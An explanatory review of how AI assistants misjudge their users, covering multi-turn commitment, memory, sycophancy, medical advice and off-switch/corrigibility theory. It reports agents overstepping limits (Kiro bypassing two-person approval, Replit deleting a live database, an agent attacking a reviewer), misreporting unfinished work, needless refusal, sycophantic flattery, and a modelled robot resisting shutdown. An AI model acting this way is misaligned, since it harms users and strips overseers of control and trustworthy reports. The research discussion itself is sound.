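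The models kept most of their ability. Their scores on their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Someone could say much the same things on two days and get a good answer on the first and a useless one on the second. Reducing the randomness in the models' output barely helped. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

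Timing seemed to matter a great deal. On the coding and maths tasks, models that first proposed a full solution in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. On the other four tasks, models usually proposed a solution straight away. This comparison doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures, since the problems models answered early may have differed from those they answered late.

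In another, more convincing experiment, they had the simulated user end the conversation by repeating everything in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a new conversation. The last message contained all the information in both cases, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) gives a formal picture of how this can happen. The user wants some target $X$ from a set of candidates $\mathcal{X}$. The assistant turns each message $i$ into a constraint $\tilde\ell_i$, which is 1 for candidates that fit the message and 0 for those that don't. After $T$ messages, the remaining candidates are

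$$\mathcal{X}_T = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : \tilde\ell_1(x) = \dots = \tilde\ell_T(x) = 1\}.$$

If the assistant misreads one message so that $\tilde\ell_i(X) = 0$, it rules out what the user wants, and all its later proposals are wrong. Suppose a user says she has to be in Paris on Tuesday, meaning first thing in the morning, and the assistant rules out flights that arrive on Monday night. Her later remarks about prices and seats will shorten the list of flights, but the one she needs is no longer on it. More information doesn't help until the assistant corrects its reading of the first message.

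In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to failed conversations. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Of 595 conversations that had failed, 303 now succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues tested 60 edits to single replies three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved issuing commands to software but fell by 13 points on coding, perhaps because the model had lost useful drafts. A model's earlier replies therefore seem to be a cause of these failures, but simply deleting them isn't a good remedy.

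Liu and colleagues blame missing information about the individual user instead. This can explain a wrong first guess, but not a wrong final answer in these tests, because by then the user has supplied every detail. Their own remedy also suggests that the assistant's replies contribute to the errors. They added a second model, a "mediator", to rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. This raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5% to 72.6%. One of the mediator's published rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore what the AI said. In theory the mediator should work by learning how a particular person expresses themselves, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users all behaved in much the same way.

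Newer models still have the problem, though most evidence suggests it is shrinking. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 lost more than 40 points in the tests by Liu and colleagues, but those tests left out summarising, where Li and colleagues found scores most stable. Letting models look up documents doesn't remove the loss either, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026).

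All of these tests used simulated users, who never objected to a wrong guess. Real people often would, which might help the assistant correct itself. But real people also forget to mention things, whereas the simulated users eventually supplied every detail, and Laban and colleagues expect larger losses with real users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence of early commitment, because follow-up questions may be harder.

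Developers can train models to hold back an answer when they lack the information to give one. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) rewarded models for this, and their score on these conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. Until such training is common, Laban and colleagues advise users to have the assistant consolidate everything they have told it, then to paste the result into a new conversation.

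### Guesses carried over from earlier conversations

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. When a request leaves something unsaid, these facts can be a better guide than what the average user wants. For example, an assistant that knows someone is vegetarian can suggest suitable recipes without being told again. But if that person is cooking for guests who eat meat, the stored fact may mislead the assistant even though it is true.

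*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 examples. Each example gave the model a question and a list of memories, ten on average. In 200 examples, some memories were irrelevant to the question, and the test was whether they distorted the answer. The median model failed on 53% of these. Another 200 examples tested sycophancy, defined here as siding with the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for a neutral answer, and the median failure rate was 97%.

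These failure rates come from examples that Pulipaka and colleagues produced with a search program, which kept rewriting the memories and questions to find the ones most likely to make models fail. They then tested the examples on models not used in the search, and people reviewed every example for realism. The results show that the weakness is widespread and easy to provoke, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

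An assistant could avoid both failures by ignoring its memories, so the remaining 100 examples had questions that a model could answer well only by using them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two tests, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. The difficulty is judging which memories are relevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems tend to retrieve memories even when none are relevant, and that models then pay too much attention to them.

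Memory also does little to fix early commitment. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the memory system Mem0, its average score in the split-up conversations rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. The model usually had the facts already but failed to work out how the user wanted to apply them.

Some users don't want the assistant to guess about them at all. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which ChatGPT began addressing people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including some who had switched off memory and personalisation.

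### Doing more than the user asked

An assistant can also understand a request and then go beyond it, as Operator did with the eggs. Boundary violations like this are the most common of the 12 kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues identified. Some of the 12 arise while the agent is working, some after something has gone wrong, and some over long use.

An AI system can overstep even when it has little autonomy. In 170 of the 261 boundary violations, the user took part in every step. For example, an Asian student at MIT asked the image generator Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She hadn't told it to leave her face alone, but few people would think to. The system presumably relied on what it had learned to associate with professional portraits from its training images, a particularly ugly case of substituting a typical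 person for the actual one.

When an agent acts on its own, the result may be impossible to undo and may affect people who never used the agent. While exploring a gym's booking system, one user's agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back. In another case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's code because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Its user had presumably wanted it to contribute code and had not thought to rule out attacks on the people who reviewed it.

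Wang and colleagues note that Operator would have returned a list if it had only been able to report what it found. An agent's permissions are therefore part of its model of the user. Designers who let an agent pay without confirmation are assuming that it can tell a question about a product from an order, or that users will say so when they don't want to buy.

Mittal and colleagues studied similar failures from the user's side. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. This left 6,623 failures in 23 categories. Acting outside the task, which they call "unsanctioned scope expansion", accounted for 7.5%.

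### Acting without asking, and asking too much

Mittal and colleagues call it "under-escalation" when an agent takes a consequential step without asking, as Operator did. This made up 4.2% of the failures. "Over-escalation", when an agent asks but should have gone ahead, made up 1.2%. Both happen because the agent is wrong about which decisions the user wants to make personally.

Language models seem to ask too few questions. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask a follow-up question. Liu and colleagues point out that users generally expect an immediate answer, so a model trained to ask about everything would be annoying. It might not be any safer either. If the agent that deleted 15 years of family photographs had asked for permission to remove each file, its user might well have stopped reading the requests long before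 it reached the photographs. Designers can calculate when a question is worth the interruption, but they need to know how much a mistake would harm that user.

Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that a person will make the decision. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The rule apparently relied on anyone with that access having an engineer's judgment. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

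Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories and rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 for seriousness, while asking too often scored 1.93. The categories rated more serious were generally rated harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Acting without asking was among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice, which makes sense because users don't see the question that the agent should have asked.

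The ratings describe only what people expected to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a fear of unfamiliar failures. But some people who said they had never experienced a failure may have missed it.

### How often agents misread their users

None of these figures is a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many tasks people gave to agents and what happened in each. Incident databases, which hold only reported cases, can also miss whole kinds of failure. An agent that asks too many questions is unlikely to be reported, and none of the 12 kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues found covers it. When they checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that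 the search missed about 230 relevant incidents.

Reddit posts have a similar problem, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. Mittal and colleagues could estimate the distortion because they also asked their survey participants which failures they had experienced. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, yet 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Across all categories, the Reddit ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by experience. The survey is also imprecise, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category and all of them used agents heavily.

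Many of the reported failures also have little to do with a wrong model of the user. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze, after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. He had already stated his wishes, so a better guess about them would not have helped. The table distinguishes failures like this from errors about the user, using the four largest categories on Reddit and six that do look like errors about the user.

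| Category | Share of failures on Reddit | What the agent did | Wrong about the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | 15.4% | Kept running without making progress | No |
| Instruction violation | 13.0% | Ignored an explicit instruction | No |
| Execution deviation | 11.5% | Departed from the expected or approved plan | Mostly not |
| Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% | Reported work it had not done | No |
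| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% | Acted outside the task | Usually |
| Under-escalation | 4.2% | Took a consequential step without asking | Usually |
| Planning failure | 1.8% | Planned work the user did not want | Usually |
| Over-escalation | 1.2% | Asked when it should have acted | Usually |
| Role boundary violation | 0.8% | Made changes when the user wanted advice | Usually |
| Unsanctioned delegation | 0.6% | Gave other agents work or access the user had not approved | Usually |

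The first four categories make up half of the failures, and the other six make up 16%. Some of the remaining categories may or may not reflect a wrong model of the user. For example, an agent that spends far more than a task is worth may have misjudged what the user would pay, or it may just be inefficient.

Plainer errors, such as ignored instructions and abandoned plans, may be becoming less common. Mittal and colleagues group these with two smaller categories as "adherence failures", which fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reports over the 18 months. They suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by delegating larger tasks. But the share could also have fallen because users complained more about other problems. Over the same period, the share of complaints about agents that waste resources or stop at the wrong time rose.

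## Giving the user's instructions too much or too little weight

Replit's agent should have obeyed its user, but obedience isn't always good for the user, because people sometimes give mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual. An assistant has to decide how strong an instruction, a correction or a thumbs-up is as evidence of what is good for the user, and that depends on how often it expects the user to be wrong.

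### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to a simple game. A robot wants what is best for a person but isn't sure how good or bad an action it is considering would be for her. It can act at once, which in effect disables its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

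Suppose a robot's action is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational. The robot needs no separate rule about accepting shutdown, because it treats a press of the switch as evidence that the action was bad.

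If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.75 \times 4(1-e) - 0.25 \times 4e = 3 - 4e,$$

which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 0.25. This is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer her a big red off switch.

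The robot can misjudge $e$ in either direction. If it believes that $e$ is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, it acts alone and gets 2 instead of 2.6. If it believes that $e$ is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it waits and gets 1.4 instead of 2. Both mistakes lower the payoff by 0.6, but the user is more likely to notice the first, because the robot ignored her, than the second, where she got what she asked for.

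The robot can also misjudge how sure it should be. If it is 95% sure that the action is good when it should be 75% sure, it won't defer to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

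According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent may do better by not deferring to a user who lacks information, even if she is perfectly rational. For example, a user who can't see that a backup exists might sensibly stop an agent from deleting files. If the agent has seen the backup but can't tell her about it, it does better by deleting the files without asking. Surprisingly, giving the user more information can sometimes make the agent defer less.

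### Obedience under a wrong model

Milli and colleagues studied a longer game, in which a person keeps giving orders and the robot learns her preferences from them. They proved that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and that it does better if the person isn't perfectly rational. To do better, the robot must sometimes disobey, since a robot that always obeys also carries out her mistaken orders.

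A robot with a wrong model of its user may do better to obey. Suppose a flight-booking assistant considers only price and journey time, but its user also has to transport a cello. She asks for a flight that is slower and more expensive than another. No weighting of price and time makes this flight the best, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and books the other one. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include extra features rather than risk leaving out one that matters.

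Misjudging how often a person errs did no harm to a robot that acts on whichever preferences best explain her orders. If the robot overestimates how often she errs, it infers stronger preferences than she has, but ranks the actions as it would with a correct estimate. A robot that also has prior beliefs about what people want is better in theory, but it has to weigh those beliefs against her orders, so, like the robot in the off-switch game, it needs to know how reliable she is.

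The robot without prior beliefs can also test its model. If the model is right, the robot should agree with almost any first order, because that order is its only evidence of what the user wants. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey during a trial period and check whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. A trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features, and robots with complete models did as well as before.

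### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these guarantees fail when the designers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the person if her preference parameter $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if it is 1, and the two values of $\theta$ are equally likely. In one robot in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates +54 instead of −50 when $\theta$ is 1.

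The faulty robot is uncertain about $\theta$, as the theory recommends, but treats its formula as certain. It calculates that the action is good whatever $\theta$ is, so no order from the person can change its decision. It also ignores a command to shut down, an outcome it values at 0. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain from all the other cases together.

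If the designers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can ask for a safe action worth 1 and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, which gives her an expected gain of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, since a faulty robot will calculate that avoiding them is better. Rewarding the robot for shutting down isn't a reliable solution either. If the reward is too large, even a working robot will shut down. If it exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch will make the robot avoid it.

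Carey also found that an assistant with a faulty model can pass the trial period if the model treats two different actions as one. For example, an email assistant might count both archiving and deleting as "removing". It would predict perfectly that its user removes newsletters, pass the trial, and then delete everything she would have archived.

Carey chose numbers that make the robot not worth using, but the argument applies to any serious error that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover. Designers can't feasibly make a robot uncertain about everything that could matter, so Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for designers to verify. The system must also have no incentive to disable the module, and Carey leaves open how to ensure this.

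### Replies and what they assume

*Human Control* (2023) keeps the assistance game and proves that the machine will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a machine that chooses between acting and asking. It assumes that anything the machine can gain by changing its own behaviour comes from an interest it shares with the person. A robot with Carey's sign error would violate that assumption.

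Other replies try to work even if the machine has the wrong goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obeying commands and keeping the off switch working above the task itself, so an error in the learned reward can't outweigh a command to shut down. This deals with the sign error, but the machine still has to recognise a command and a working switch, so it could fail in the same way as the email assistant.

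*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the machine has a sound goal but doesn't respond to what the user tells it. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the second.

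Suppose she wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes she builds as she would alone, it expects people who want the second shape to start at the side half the time too. Its belief in the first shape rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting on top would have ruled out the first shape, so she can't get it either way, however rational the robot believes her to be.

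Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the user chooses her move as a signal. If she wanted the second shape, she would start on top to avoid confusion, so when she places a block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the first. With this robot, she can get either shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

The guarantee requires a perfectly rational user who signals, and a task in which every goal has its own signal that takes no extra effort to send. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even if the model is inaccurate, but people can have more control and still get worse results. If people don't signal, half of those who want the second shape will start at the side and get the first. With the 80% starting belief, the robot then builds the right shape 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the robot that ignores signals.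 The new robot does better only if more than half of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it in calculations, not with real users.

### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

The opposite mistake is *over-deference*, in which an assistant treats the user's input as stronger evidence of what is good for them than it is. The clearest evidence of this mistake comes from chatbots. Its best-known form is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much.

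On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, which fits the high rates of agreement with stored beliefs in the memory tests described earlier.

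OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because, like the training, they treated users' approval as a measure of what was good for them. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its published guidelines, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

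### How approval becomes agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare pairs of replies. A reward model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this can produce sycophancy. In the ideal case, the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ after training is

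$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the learned score and $k$ is how strongly training favours high scores.

Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and people prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model scores the agreeing reply $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^k$, where $k$ is how strongly training optimizes for the score. With $k = 5$, the chatbot agrees 65% of the time, and with $k = 10$, 94%. Training has turned the raters' mild preference into a strong habit. More ratings wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts the raters' preferences perfectly. The error is assuming that raters prefer what is good for the user.

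Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval therefore doesn't always produce sycophancy, and often reduces it.

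Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because someone with a false belief may prefer to hear it confirmed. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41. But the developer needs to know which beliefs are false, and has no reference list of correct answers to questions such as whether someone should apologise to their sister.

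### What agreement does to users

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), was about personal conflicts. The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

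They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In related experiments with imagined conflicts, supportive replies had a similar effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, and whether the tone was warm or neutral.

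There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody could check who was right in the real conflicts, and some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right. But the effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong.

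*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person. A sycophantic assistant picks examples that fit the user's theory. If the user takes these examples for a fair sample, each one makes them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The user is then in much the same position as the system that didn't know the shopper could see only one package. In an experiment with number sequences that followed a hidden rule, people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, a small change compared with the variation between people.

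These experiments measured beliefs and intentions, but people also seem to act on what assistants tell them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that depend on the user's values. Users appeared to follow some of the scripts word for word.

Users may not reward an assistant for being more candid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very sycophantic one 4.47. But they talked to both for about the same length of time, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean people will leave.

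### Overriding a competent user

An assistant that trusts its own judgment over the user's can do just as much harm. Suppose a user is right about 90% of the claims she makes in her own field, and an assistant judges them correctly 85% of the time. The assistant will be wrong on 10 claims in 100 if it always agrees with her, and on 15 if it always follows its own judgment. A developer who reduces sycophancy by making the assistant contradict people more often would make it less accurate for her.

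Assistants can also override a user's choice of method. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic paternalism" for systems that ignore the procedure a user asked for because handing the work to a tool seems more efficient. When the researchers removed the tools for delegating work, two of the three models tested went from never following the instructions to always following them. Those two had evidently been able to follow the procedure all along.

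An assistant can refuse needlessly because it misjudges who is asking. Suppose an answer about drug doses gives most people 4 units of benefit but does 100 units of harm if the person uses it to hurt themselves. Refusing is right if more than about 4% of those who ask would do so. If the true figure is 1% and the assistant assumes 10%, it refuses everyone and forgoes an average net benefit of almost 3 units per request. That loss falls mostly on nurses, carers and people with headaches.

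After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. In the off-switch game, a single default can do worse than a policy adjusted to the user. If half of the users err 10% of the time and the other half 40%, always waiting for the user's decision and always acting alone are each worth 2 on average. An assistant that could tell the two groups apart would average 2.3. It could ask users how good their judgment is, but those who overrate it will probably do so in their answers too.

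## Advice to people who cannot or do not check it

Leaving a decision to the user helps only if the user can tell good advice from bad. A medical chatbot, for example, relies on patients to mention the symptoms that matter, follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. These assumptions are convenient to test in medicine because doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand and researchers can count how many people reach it.

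### Where correct advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that might arise at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could point to.

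Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People in the control group, who looked up the problem themselves, chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

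Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out information needed for a correct answer. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of all the conversations.

A doctor would have asked more questions, since patients often don't know which symptoms matter. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask but no objective that would lead them to. Training teaches them to continue text and to produce replies that people like, but not to notice a missing fact. The models in the snowball problem had the same weakness, but they always received the missing fact eventually.

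Several users also steered the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the model little room to suggest anything else. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a subtler form of steering, in which a patient tells the story in a way that favours the diagnosis they already believe. One participant in the UK study held back some information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it, which is a sensible way to check advice but also makes the advice worse.

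The rest of the loss came after the models had answered. About two-thirds of conversations contained a relevant condition, but only about a third of users' final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

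It is hard to blame users for missing bad advice, because good and bad answers could look alike. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant explained their decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a poor guide when a model sounds confident whether it is right or wrong.

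The drop from 94.9% to about a third probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had an advantage over people who usually listed one. The course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to choose exactly one, and that gap was at least 12 points on average. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are frightened.

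### Tests without real users

Bean and colleagues tested whether developers could use simulated patients instead of recruiting 1,298 people. They had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, using the same scenarios and the same three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, which was much better than the human participants did.

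The simulated patients' success at naming conditions in a given scenario had no relationship to real people's success in it, and for choosing a course of action the relationship was weak. Developers therefore couldn't correct for the simulation's optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Exam questions weren't a reliable substitute for real users either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

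These conversations all took place between August and October 2024, with three models that are now old. Newer models do better when researchers test them without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a problem was or left out warning signs. This test can't show whether patients would now supply the right facts or follow the right advice.

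Newer models have become somewhat better at handling facts that arrive in pieces, which is some reason for optimism. Users' choices among the suggestions may be harder to improve, since they depend on what the user knows. A more accurate model could help by suggesting fewer wrong conditions, but it could also make people less likely to question the wrong ones that remain.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

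Even doctors can gain little from using a chatbot, though they should be better at it than patients because they know which facts matter and can recognise an implausible diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement when doctors received the information about a patient in stages.

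One danger for doctors is *automation bias*, which means following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission), or missing something because the system didn't point it out (an error of omission), despite available evidence that the system is wrong.

Sánchez reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

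These figures are historical and don't estimate what happens in hospitals today. Researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The comparison is also between right and wrong advice, without a no-advice baseline, so the gap includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones.

Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still make these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three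 of the six recommendations.

About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received the faulty recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower across all six cases, after statistical adjustment. If the harm was confined to the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

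The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level reached without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. The review also notes that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't consistently help.

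Doctors sometimes follow wrong AI advice even when their own check gives them the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees rated the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation to fit the AI in 19.4% of cases.

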